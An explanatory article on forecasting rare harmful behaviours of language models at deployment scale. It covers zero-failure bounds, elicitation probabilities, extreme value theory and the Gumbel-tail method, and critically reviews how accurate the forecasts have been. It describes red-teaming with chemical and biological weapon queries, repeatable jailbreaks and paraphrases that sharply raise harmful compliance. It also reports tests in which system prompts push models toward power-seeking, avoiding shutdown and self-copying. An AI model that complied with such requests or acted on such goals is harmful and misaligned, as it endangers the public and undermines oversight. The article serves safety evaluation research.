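# Can a forecast of rare AI failures at deployment scale be validated before release?

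## What is being forecast, and why can it not simply be measured?

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a developer tests it for unwanted behaviour. Staff give the model a batch of queries, called the evaluation set, and count how many responses contain, say, working instructions for making a poison. Forecasting rare failures means using the test results to predict what the model will do across all its use, including failures too rare to have appeared in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, set out the problem in the form later papers have used, and most of the definitions below come from it.

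Rare failures are hard to measure before release because evaluation sets are much smaller than deployment traffic. An evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while ChatGPT's consumer plans received 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The volume has probably grown since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at more than 1 billion, though it gives no message total. Each model handles only part of this traffic, because ChatGPT uses several, but the count also leaves out business accounts.

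The extrapolation ratio is n/m, where m is the number of evaluation queries and n is the number of queries in deployment. With m = 1,000 and one day of that 2025 traffic as n, the ratio is about 2.6 million, or 6.4 orders of magnitude.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a failure, independently of the others. The chance that a million queries all pass is then

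$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

which leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same sum as an average and get one failure per million queries. The two figures agree, since some batches of a million bring no failure and others bring two or three. A developer who ran 1,000 test queries on this model would see a clean result 999 times in 1,000. At 2.6 billion queries a day, the model would fail about 2,600 times a day.

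Doctors have the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not happened yet. If the true failure rate is r, then m independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − r)^m. Setting that probability to 5% gives r ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed*, a paper on hospital safety, gives the example of a ward that takes 100 low-risk heart patients off electronic monitoring and sees no cardiac arrests. The rule puts the upper limit on the arrest rate at about 3%, which is still high for such a serious event.

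A language model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail three million times in a billion queries, or nearly eight million times in a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

Three million is an upper limit rather than a prediction, because the 1,000 clean tests are also compatible with a failure rate of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that 95% bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. Similarly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' use of the rule can assign some side effects a higher frequency than they really have. There is also no neutral number to use instead. After 1,000 clean tests, a Bayesian analyst who started from a uniform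 prior on the failure rate would expect a rate of about 1 in 1,000. The equally standard Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 2,000, a difference of about half a million failures per billion queries.

The rule has the advantage of requiring no assumption about which queries fail or why. It assumes only that the test queries are random draws from the queries that users will send. If they are not, there is a distribution shift, and the bound no longer applies. Because the rule assumes so little, halving the bound requires doubling the number of tests. To lower it to one failure in a billion, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, more than a whole day of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in 2025, and a person or an automated system would have to grade every response.

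### Getting more out of each query

The alternative is to get more than a pass or a fail from each test. A chatbot normally picks each next word at random, weighted by probabilities that the model computes, so it may refuse a query one time and comply with the same query another time. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One of their running examples is a request for instructions on making chlorine gas. If the model complies with this request once in 10,000 times and otherwise refuses, the elicitation probability p is 0.0001, and an evaluation that samples only one response will almost certainly record a pass.

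Queries like this seem to be common. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse, and gave them to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). When they took one response per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead drew 10,000 responses per request by random sampling, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B started at the same 1.6% but reached 63.9%. The best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

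The "at least one in 10,000" measure is very sensitive to grading errors. An automated judge scored the responses, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless response in every 10,000 on average, 63% of perfectly safe queries would look unsafe. But when the same judge graded Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one response on fewer than a fifth of the queries. Unless its error rate varies a lot between models, such errors can't account for most of Llama's 74%.

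The size of p also depends on what counts as the behaviour. For most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, but it understates the risk because it misses every other wording of the same instructions. Their second proxy was the probability of one telling keyword within that sentence. This also takes a single pass and gives higher values, but it measures the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The fraction of freely sampled responses that contain useful instructions is closest to the real concern, but it takes much more computation to measure, since a query with p = 0.0001 needs thousands of samples before one such response appears.

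Whichever version a developer picks, it turns 1,000 passes into 1,000 numbers, and the largest of them show how near the model came to failing. To make the forecast, the developer finds a pattern in how those largest values grow with the number of queries and extends it to deployment scale.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues distinguish three quantities that could be forecast, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know which one is being forecast.

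Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries:

$$\max_{i\le n}\; p_i.$$

The worst query's p matters most where an attacker can find that query and repeat it. A jailbreak with p = 0.01 fails 99 times in 100, but someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer. The worst query's p is therefore the number to use when deciding whether a model's safeguards on a dangerous subject are strong enough for open access. Jones and colleagues forecast it with the tail quantile Q(n), the level that a randomly drawn query exceeds with probability 1/n. By the same arithmetic, the worst of n queries exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even perfect knowledge of Q(n) would leave some uncertainty about the worst query in a particular deployment.

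Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

$$\Pr\,[\,p(x) > \tau\,].$$

Here a query counts only if it routinely brings out the behaviour. In one set of experiments, the queries were system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to turn a general model into, for example, a sales or health assistant. A system prompt counted as a failure if it made the model more likely than not to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. If one system prompt in 100,000 did this and customers wrote a million prompts, about ten products would have a persistent fault. A developer could use this number to decide whether to retrain the model before release or deal with the bad configurations one at a time.

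Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

For harms where a single instance is too many, the decision to release a model depends on this figure. How widely to release it also depends partly on this figure, because it rises with n. A model may be acceptable for a trial with 10,000 queries but not for the general public.

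Two models can have the same aggregate risk but very different worst-query risks and behaviour frequencies. Suppose models A and B each receive a million queries. In model A, every query has an elicitation probability of p = 0.000001. In model B, one query has p = 0.63 and the rest have p = 0. Both have an aggregate risk of 63%, but worst-query risk is one in a million for A and 0.63 for B. With a threshold of 0.5, the behaviour frequency is zero for A and one in a million for B. The developer of model B can find and patch the query responsible, but model A has no particular query to patch. Jones and colleagues found a pattern like model A's in their misuse experiments, where aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

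### What it would mean to validate the forecast

People who call such a forecast "validated" may have any of three checks in mind, and the checks differ greatly in strength.

The weakest check is goodness of fit, which is how closely the extrapolated curve matches the evaluation results used to produce it. Jones and colleagues plotted the largest elicitation probabilities from repeated sampling and found that many of the plots, though not all, followed the expected straight line once n was large enough. A bad fit is a good reason to reject a forecast, but a good fit is much less informative because many curves can agree over the range of the data and diverge beyond it.

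A more demanding test works at an intermediate scale. The developer makes the forecast from a small evaluation set and compares it with a much larger batch of queries not used in the fitting. For each of 19 dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These were real predictions because they could have failed. But the simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, and the researchers concede that they "could in principle be evaluation sets themselves". For aggregate risk, the simulated deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but these were drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000, so the test could not include any kind of query too rare to appear in that pool.

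Only a comparison at the target scale, between the forecast and what the model does across the billions of queries it actually receives, would settle the matter directly. No developer can make that comparison before release. Cost is part of the reason, as Jones and colleagues say, but a bigger budget would not solve the problem. A developer who could run and grade a billion representative queries would have measured the risk and would have no use for a forecast. And the real queries don't exist yet. Users will write them after release, partly in response to what they discover the model can do, and attackers will adjust theirs as they go. (Aircraft software and self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty.)

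Jones and colleagues write that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot", but even on that plot, extrapolating from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic covers more than three times the distance of a test that goes from 1,000 to 90,000. The forecast spans 6.4 powers of ten, while the test spans about two. In queries, the test extrapolates by a factor of 90, and getting from 90,000 to one day of that traffic takes a further factor of about 29,000.

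Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the paper, compares the method to taking a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how such a forecast could fail. Many lakes in summer have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and readings from the warm water above it give little hint of where it begins. A language model could similarly have a hidden failure mode, a kind of query on which it fails far more often. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), in its analysis of forecast error, allows for such queries to be absent from the evaluation and present at deployment. If they made up one in ten million queries, a test on 90,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any, while 2.6 billion messages would contain about 260.

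## How does tail-fitting turn a small evaluation into a forecast?

A developer who wants to extend the pattern in a model's highest elicitation probabilities needs a reason to expect one pattern rather than another. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, provides such a reason. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) introduces the theory's main theorem as a relative of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws from a distribution with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve. If the largest of many independent draws, once shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution must be one of three, which *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020), a short review, lists as the Gumbel, the Fréchet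 and the Weibull.

Which form appears depends on the upper tail, meaning how quickly the chance of exceeding a level falls as the level rises. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) match each form to a kind of tail. A Fréchet tail falls as a power of the level, so far enough out, each doubling of the level divides the chance of exceeding it by about the same factor. New records in such data often exceed the old ones by a wide margin. For example, the largest of N draws from a Cauchy distribution is typically about N/π. A Gumbel tail usually has no upper limit but falls faster than any power. The exponential and normal distributions both have Gumbel tails, and their largest values grow slowly, roughly as log N for the exponential and √(2 log N) standard deviations for the normal, using natural logarithms. A Weibull tail stops at an upper limit. If the draws are evenly spread between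 0 and 1, the largest of N typically falls short of 1 by about 1/N.

The exponential case takes only a few lines to work out, and the forecasting method relies on it. Suppose a draw exceeds the level w with probability e^(−w). All N draws stay below w with probability (1 − e^(−w))^N. Writing w as log N + z gives

$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{N}\right)^{N} \longrightarrow e^{-e^{-z}},$$

which is the Gumbel distribution. The level log N is the one that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, so it is the tail quantile Q(N). However large N becomes, the largest draw stays within a few units of it. For a thousand draws log N is 6.9, and for a billion it is 20.7.

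### The shape of a tail

To forecast all three kinds of risk, a developer needs the whole upper tail and not only its largest member. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) sets out, covers this. If the largest values tend to one of the three forms, then the amounts by which high draws exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, write the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than x as

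$$\Pr(X-u>x \mid X>u)\approx\begin{cases}\left(1+\xi x/\sigma\right)^{-1/\xi} & \xi\neq 0\\ e^{-x/\sigma} & \xi=0.\end{cases}$$

The scale σ stretches or compresses the tail, and the tail shape ξ determines which of the three forms applies. When ξ is above 0, the tail is Fréchet, and at ξ = 1 or more it is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. When ξ is below 0, the tail is Weibull and ends at a distance σ/|ξ| above the threshold. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential, so the log of the survival probability (the chance of exceeding a level) falls in a straight line as the level rises.

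Extrapolation is possible because, if the excesses over one threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the excesses over any higher threshold do too, with the same ξ. A developer who knows σ and ξ in the part of the tail that the evaluation reached can therefore calculate the rest of the tail.

The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate from a handful of points. Belzile and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples from a gamma distribution, whose limiting ξ is 0, with about 20 values above the threshold in each. In some samples the best-fitting ξ was −1, which implies a hard upper limit that the true distribution doesn't have. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing ξ at 0, so they only need to fit a straight line to ten values.

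### Why expect the Gumbel form?

An elicitation probability p can't exceed 1, so on its own scale it has a hard upper limit. Jones and colleagues work instead with the elicitation score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which has no limit in either direction. A p of 0.0001 becomes a score of −2.22, 0.01 becomes −1.53, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Any score converts back into a valid probability, so the forecast can't produce a p above 1.

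Their argument for a Gumbel tail on this scale is an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. Researchers have found that the log of a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the log of computing power rises, and the loss is itself minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Picking the highest elicitation probability among n queries is also a kind of optimisation, with n in the place of computing power. By analogy, then, for some constants c and d,

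$$-\log\left(-\log \max_{i\le n} p_i\right)\approx c\log n+d.$$

Jones and colleagues present this as intuition, not proof. The analogy is fairly loose. Training adjusts a model step by step to lower the loss, whereas drawing more queries is a blind search. How fast that search improves depends on how varied the queries are.

Jones and colleagues also point out that assuming a Gumbel form for the maximum is more general than assuming this equation, since the theorem covers a great many distributions. That is true, but the more general assumption doesn't guarantee a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the normal distribution as a counterexample. Its maximum tends to the Gumbel form, yet the log of its survival probability at a level τ is roughly −τ²/2, a curve that keeps bending downwards. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*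 (2024) likewise notes that a normal distribution has shape 0 but that its scale σ changes as the threshold rises. Any short stretch of the tail looks straight, but the slope changes from one stretch to the next. A forecast over six powers of ten needs the same slope throughout. The analogy would provide that if it held, but the theorem alone does not, so the appendix in which Jones and colleagues derive a straight tail from the Gumbel limit proves less than they need.

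Jones and colleagues suggest that later work could test how well each of the three forms fits before making a forecast. For now, the case for the Gumbel form depends mostly on how accurate the forecasts have been.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method takes five steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of the m evaluation queries, either from the model's own probabilities or by sampling.
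2. Convert each p into an elicitation score.
3. Keep the ten highest scores and give the i-th highest an estimated survival probability S of i/m. With 1,000 queries, the top score gets 1/1,000 and the tenth gets 10/1,000.
4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the survival probability 1/n and read off the score.

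When p is estimated by sampling, a query that never produces the behaviour in the sample gets an estimated p of 0 and a score of minus infinity, which can't be used to fit a line. Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per query when they measured p this way, and went up to 500 for any substance with fewer than ten queries above zero. To save effort, they suggest stopping early on queries that clearly won't reach the top ten.

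The line in the fourth step comes from the Gumbel distribution's upper tail. With location μ and scale β, the survival probability is

$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right).$$

For large ψ the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny. This leaves

$$\log S(\psi)\approx-\frac{\psi}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta},$$

so a = −1/β and b = μ/β. For the fifth step, setting S = 1/n gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

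$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print this formula with log n − b in place of log n + b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. The developer computes exp(−exp(−Q(n))) to turn the score back into a probability.

Using only the top ten scores is a compromise between two dangers that *Extremes and regular variation* describes. Keeping only the very highest values may leave too little data, while going further down brings in values that reflect ordinary cases rather than the tail. Whatever the size m of the evaluation set, the top ten scores run from a survival probability of 10/m to 1/m, which is one power of ten. The developer measures the slope over that range and applies it to every further power of ten in the forecast.

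### A worked example

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The score at the top 1% is −2.2, which corresponds to p = 0.00012, and the score at the top 0.1% is −1.9, or p = 0.00125. To keep the arithmetic short, let the other eight of the top ten scores lie on the line between these two. The survival probability falls by a factor of ten while the score rises by 0.3, so

$$a=-\frac{\log 10}{0.3}\approx-7.68,\qquad b\approx-21.49.$$

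Each further tenfold increase in queries adds another 0.3 to the score.

| Queries n | Score Q(n) | Elicitation probability | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.00012 | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 0.00125 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.0071 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.3 | 0.0255 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 | forecast |
| 1,000,000,000 | −0.1 | 0.33 | forecast |

In an evaluation where the riskiest query produced the behaviour about once in 800 tries, the developer would forecast a query that produces it one time in three at a billion queries. (With the misprinted formula, the score at 1,000 queries would be +3.7, or p = 0.98, when the measured value is 0.00125. The error is therefore almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the experiments.)

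The last column of probabilities is the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, the developer starts from a threshold and uses the line to find the n at which Q(n) reaches it. The frequency is then 1/n. A threshold of p = 0.1 is a score of −0.83, which the line reaches at about 3.6 million queries, so about one query in 3.6 million would exceed the threshold, or about 280 in a billion. For a threshold of 0.5, the frequency is one in 36 billion.

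Jones and colleagues estimate aggregate risk by simulation, because every query contributes to it, not only the worst one. For each simulated deployment query, they draw a random position in the distribution of elicitation probabilities. If the position falls within the range the evaluation covered, they use the measured value, and if it falls in the top 1/m, they use the fitted line. They then combine the probabilities to get the chance of at least one failure.

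In the example, the riskiest 1% of queries alone would produce an expected 0.68 failures per 100,000 queries, which gives a 49% chance of at least one. The worst single query at that scale has a forecast failure probability of only 0.0255. At a billion queries, the same 1% would produce about 6,800 failures, and any failures from the other 99% would add to that total.

The billion-query figures depend heavily on the assumption that ξ is 0. If the tail had the same scale at the one-in-1,000 level but a ξ of 0.1, the worst-query forecast for a billion queries would be 0.87 instead of 0.33. With a ξ of −0.1, the forecast would be 0.08, and no query could exceed 0.16.

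The formula used to turn ranks into survival probabilities also affects the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum use i/(m + 1) and Jones and colleagues use i/m, a difference that barely changes the fitted line. Another common rule, (i − 0.5)/m, has a larger effect because it treats the top score in 1,000 as a one-in-2,000 event. For ten scores lying exactly on the line above, it makes the fitted slope about 25% steeper and lowers the billion-query forecast from 0.33 to 0.19. Schwarzer and Niekum consider the choice of formula unlikely to dominate the error. That seems right, since the forecasts are often off by a factor of ten or more, but a factor of 1.8 is still a large change to get from the choice of formula alone.

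### Q(n) is not an upper bound

Even if the line is exactly right, the worst query exceeds Q(n) in about 63% of deployments, so the 0.0255 in the table is not an upper limit for 100,000 queries.

The Gumbel distribution determines how far the worst query's elicitation probability exceeds the forecast. In the example, that probability would fall between about 0.015 and 0.083 in 90% of deployments of 100,000 queries, and between 0.28 and 0.47 in 90% of deployments of a billion. To find a level that the worst query will stay under 95% of the time, a developer can read the line at about 20 times the planned number of queries. These ranges reflect only chance variation in which queries arrive, and errors in the line itself add further uncertainty.

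### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that the tail is straight, including at the ten scores used in the fit. Schwarzer and Niekum list exponential and gamma distributions among those that approximately meet this assumption, and normal, log-normal, Pareto and bounded distributions among those that don't. A normal curve drawn through the two measured points in the example gives 0.015 at 100,000 queries and 0.12 at a billion, while the straight line gives 0.0255 and 0.33. The straight line therefore overestimates risk when the tail is normal, but it would underestimate risk for a Pareto tail, which is heavier than exponential.

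A tail can also become straight only beyond the range the evaluation covers. The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises indefinitely, but it doesn't establish how high the threshold must be for a particular model and set of queries. Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that finite-sample corrections are especially large for normally distributed data.

The second assumption is that the evaluation set represents deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number, which rules out distribution shift. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the evaluation set must be large enough to reach the part of the tail that determines failures at deployment scale. A hidden failure mode violates this condition even when the traffic stays the same, and the developer cannot detect it from the ten scores.

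The classical theorem also treats the draws as independent. Real queries are not independent, because users copy successful jailbreaks from one another. Much of Pruszczyk and Schehr's text is about strongly correlated data, for which the three classical forms can fail.

### The log-normal baseline

To judge whether modelling the tail is worthwhile, Jones and colleagues compare it with a simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline, which treats all m elicitation scores as draws from one normal distribution. The name comes from the equivalent assumption that −log p follows a log-normal distribution. The developer computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores and calculates the expected maximum of n draws. For aggregate risk, the developer samples repeatedly from the fitted distribution. Because the baseline fits the normal distribution to scores rather than probabilities, it can't produce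 an impossible probability either.

With 1,000 evaluation queries, 990 of the scores the baseline uses are outside the top ten. The baseline therefore extrapolates from the model's behavior on ordinary queries and will mostly miss any different pattern among the riskiest ones. Jones and colleagues found that the Gumbel-tail method was more accurate than the baseline on average for all three measures of risk in their misuse experiments.

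Their comparison doesn't isolate the reason, though, because the two methods differ in both the data they use and the tail shape they assume. The Gumbel-tail method fits a straight tail to the top ten scores, while the baseline fits a curved tail to all the scores. Fitting a normal curve to only the top ten would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the shape, and would have been a more relevant baseline for long extrapolations.

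## How accurate have the forecasts been where they could be checked?

The main test of the Gumbel-tail method is the one that Jones and colleagues ran when they introduced it, using Anthropic models from 2024. Ten of their 19 dangerous substances were chemical and nine were biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the 100,000 queries for each. The researchers discarded any query that already contained the keyword in the answer, since an attacker who needs the answer wouldn't know it. They then computed elicitation probabilities for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. (A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant.)

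### The worst query

In the tests of worst-query risk, the extrapolation ratio ranged from 10 (1,000 queries to 10,000) to 900 (100 queries to 90,000). The researchers scored each forecast by its log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual probability. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10, as when the forecast is 0.001 and the worst query's actual probability is 0.01. A log error of 2 means it was off by a factor of 100.

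The average log error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. A typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 47 with the Gumbel-tail method and about 235 with the baseline.

That sounds worse than another of their results, that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Both can hold only if the other 28% were very far off. Even if every one of the good forecasts had missed by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to miss by a factor of about 2,500 on average. If the good forecasts typically missed by a factor of three, that average rises to about 50,000. So a developer who used the method on these queries would usually get within a factor of ten, but more than a quarter of the forecasts would be off by a factor of thousands on average. Jones and colleagues attached no uncertainty ranges to the forecasts,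 so the developer would have little basis for telling the two cases apart.

The reported average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the probabilities were themselves tiny. If a query's true probability is 0.001, a forecast of one in a billion is too low by a factor of a million, yet its absolute error is only about 0.001.

The Gumbel-tail method was much more accurate with larger evaluation sets. Averaged over all deployment sizes, its typical miss fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 evaluation queries to about 22 with 1,000. The baseline barely improved. The ratio of deployment size to evaluation size is a poor guide to the error on its own. Forecasts from 100 queries to 10,000, a ratio of 100, missed by a factor of about 140, while forecasts from 1,000 to 80,000, a ratio of 80, missed by a factor of about 27. The ten scores used in the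 fit are the top 10% of a set of 100 but the top 1% of a set of 1,000, and Jones and colleagues suggest that larger sets get further into the true tail.

In their introduction, the researchers highlight forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% came within a factor of ten, but the 72% figure is probably the better guide. They write that accuracy declines as the number of deployment queries grows, yet at every evaluation size the Gumbel-tail error drops between 80,000 and 90,000 queries, in one case from 1.87 to 1.33. Discarding the keyword queries may have left some substances with too few queries for the largest test, so the 90,000-query results may cover an easier group of substances. This is only a guess, because the baseline's errors show no similar drop.

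### Too high or too low?

An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, because it could lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it looks. The Gumbel-tail method gave underestimates in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Jones and colleagues would expect an unbiased method to give underestimates in 50% of cases.

A perfect forecast of Q(n), which the Gumbel-tail method estimates, would be too low in about 63% of the tests, not 50%. The method's forecasts were too low in only 34%, so it has a strong upward bias. The baseline forecasts the expected maximum score, which the worst query should exceed a little over 40% of the time. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of the tests, so it has a strong downward bias.

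Forecasts that are too high are safer than forecasts that are too low, at least for a single release decision, but the bias may not stay small. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high and that the excess grew with the length of the forecast.

### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

For behaviour frequency, the researchers switched from the probability of a whole sentence to the probability of its keyword, because whole-sentence probabilities rarely reach a threshold high enough to matter. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance and set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made a forecast only when fewer than 1 in m queries exceeded the threshold, so that a typical evaluation set would contain no such query.

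The average log error fell from 0.84 with 100 evaluation queries to 0.76 with 1,000, or from a factor of about 7 to about 6. The error of the baseline, a curve fitted to all the queries, rose from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000. This may be partly because the larger sets qualified only for rarer events, but the baseline was still clearly useless here. If the true frequency were one in 50,000, an error of a factor of 11,000 would give a forecast of one in several hundred million.

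When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all the evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error fell to a factor of about 2.4. A developer with a single evaluation set can't average forecasts this way, so the relevant figure is the error of individual forecasts.

The test of aggregate-risk forecasts again used the probability of the fixed sentence, in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average log error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the baseline. These correspond to errors by factors of about 19 and 330. The Gumbel-tail error rose only slightly as deployments grew, from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to 23 at 500,000.

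### Counting actual responses

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting the sampled responses that contained the keyword anywhere. They used 10,000 queries per setting and kept only the substances for which none of the first 100 queries reached p = 0.5. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to make forecasts for between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

For worst-query risk, the forecast's average absolute log error was 0.172, a factor of about 1.5, though the appendix gives 0.12. The researchers couldn't use the log-normal baseline here because too many ordinary queries never produced the keyword and so had no usable score. They instead compared the forecast with the assumption that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. That assumption was off by a factor of about 3.

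Most of the difference between the error factors of 1.5 and 47 probably comes from what was measured. With 100 responses per query, the lowest measurable p above zero is 0.01 and the highest is 1, so a forecast within that range can be wrong by at most about a factor of 100. The probability of an exact sentence can be many orders of magnitude below 0.01, which leaves room for much larger errors.

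Developers would most want advance warning of failures in which every evaluation query stayed below 0.5 but some deployment query went above it. In this test, the method predicted 75% of those crossings, though that figure doesn't cover false alarms. For behaviour frequency, the error was a factor of about 6, close to the result for keyword probabilities.

### Misaligned choices

In the system prompt experiments, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate roughly 100,000 prompts. They then asked the same model two-option questions under each prompt about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Here, p was the probability of the misaligned answer.

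On individual questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the baseline. Many of these questions were easy because some system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Where no prompt had, the factors were 1.5 for the Gumbel-tail method and 1.9 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well, with the baseline having a slightly smaller absolute error and a slightly larger log error.

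The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 for the frequency of system prompts with p above 0.5, even though the method can forecast the worst prompt's p to within 15%. The frequency errors are larger because p rises slowly as n grows, so a small error in p becomes a large error in how many queries reach that level. In the previous section's worked example, p rose from 0.0255 to 0.066 between 100,000 and a million queries, so a forecast that was off by a factor of 2.6 in p would be off by a factor of ten in frequency. Developers who want to know how many faulty products to expect should look at the frequency errors, even if the worst-query errors are small.

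These questions were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

### Using the forecasts to make a choice

The researchers also tested the forecasts on a practical decision. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. With a fixed budget, an automated red-teamer can use many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The researchers forecast whether tens of thousands of queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku would turn up a higher p than a tenth to a hundredth as many from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

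Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better of two options 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% from always picking the model that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The test required only a ranking, not an accurate number.

### What the design could not test

In all these experiments, the evaluation and "deployment" queries came from the same pool, and for the dangerous substances a single model wrote each main pool from a single instruction. This fits the assumption that the two sets differ only in number, but it makes forecasting easier than it would be for a real deployment. Queries written from one instruction probably resemble each other much more than messages from millions of people do, so a hidden failure mode is less likely.

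The largest tests also rest on few independent comparisons. A pool of 100,000 queries can supply nine separate tests with 10,000 deployment queries each, but only one with 50,000 or more. With 19 substances and four models, each evaluation size had at most 76 comparisons at each of the larger deployment sizes, and the 60,000-query and 90,000-query tests had to share many of their queries. Two of the four models were base models, which no developer would offer to the public as a chatbot, and the published averages don't separate them from the two assistants.

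For aggregate risk, simulated deployments of more than 100,000 queries had to reuse queries from the same pool. A fresh set of 500,000 queries would have had a five-in-six chance of containing one riskier than any in the pool. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that resampling slightly understates the true risk above 100,000 queries. The understatement may indeed be slight when the risk is spread over many queries, as it often was in their data. But the nearly constant errors between 100,000 and 500,000 queries are weak evidence that the method holds up at that scale, because the simulated deployments used to check it could not include queries riskier than those already in the pool.

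### How far rewording moves the estimates

Elicitation probabilities also depend heavily on the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each. They asked for plain paraphrases, not attempts to get around safety training. They then estimated p for each version by importance sampling, which needs fewer samples than counting failures directly.

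Rewording a request could change p by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases raised p for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. On the same request, p rose from about one in eight million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

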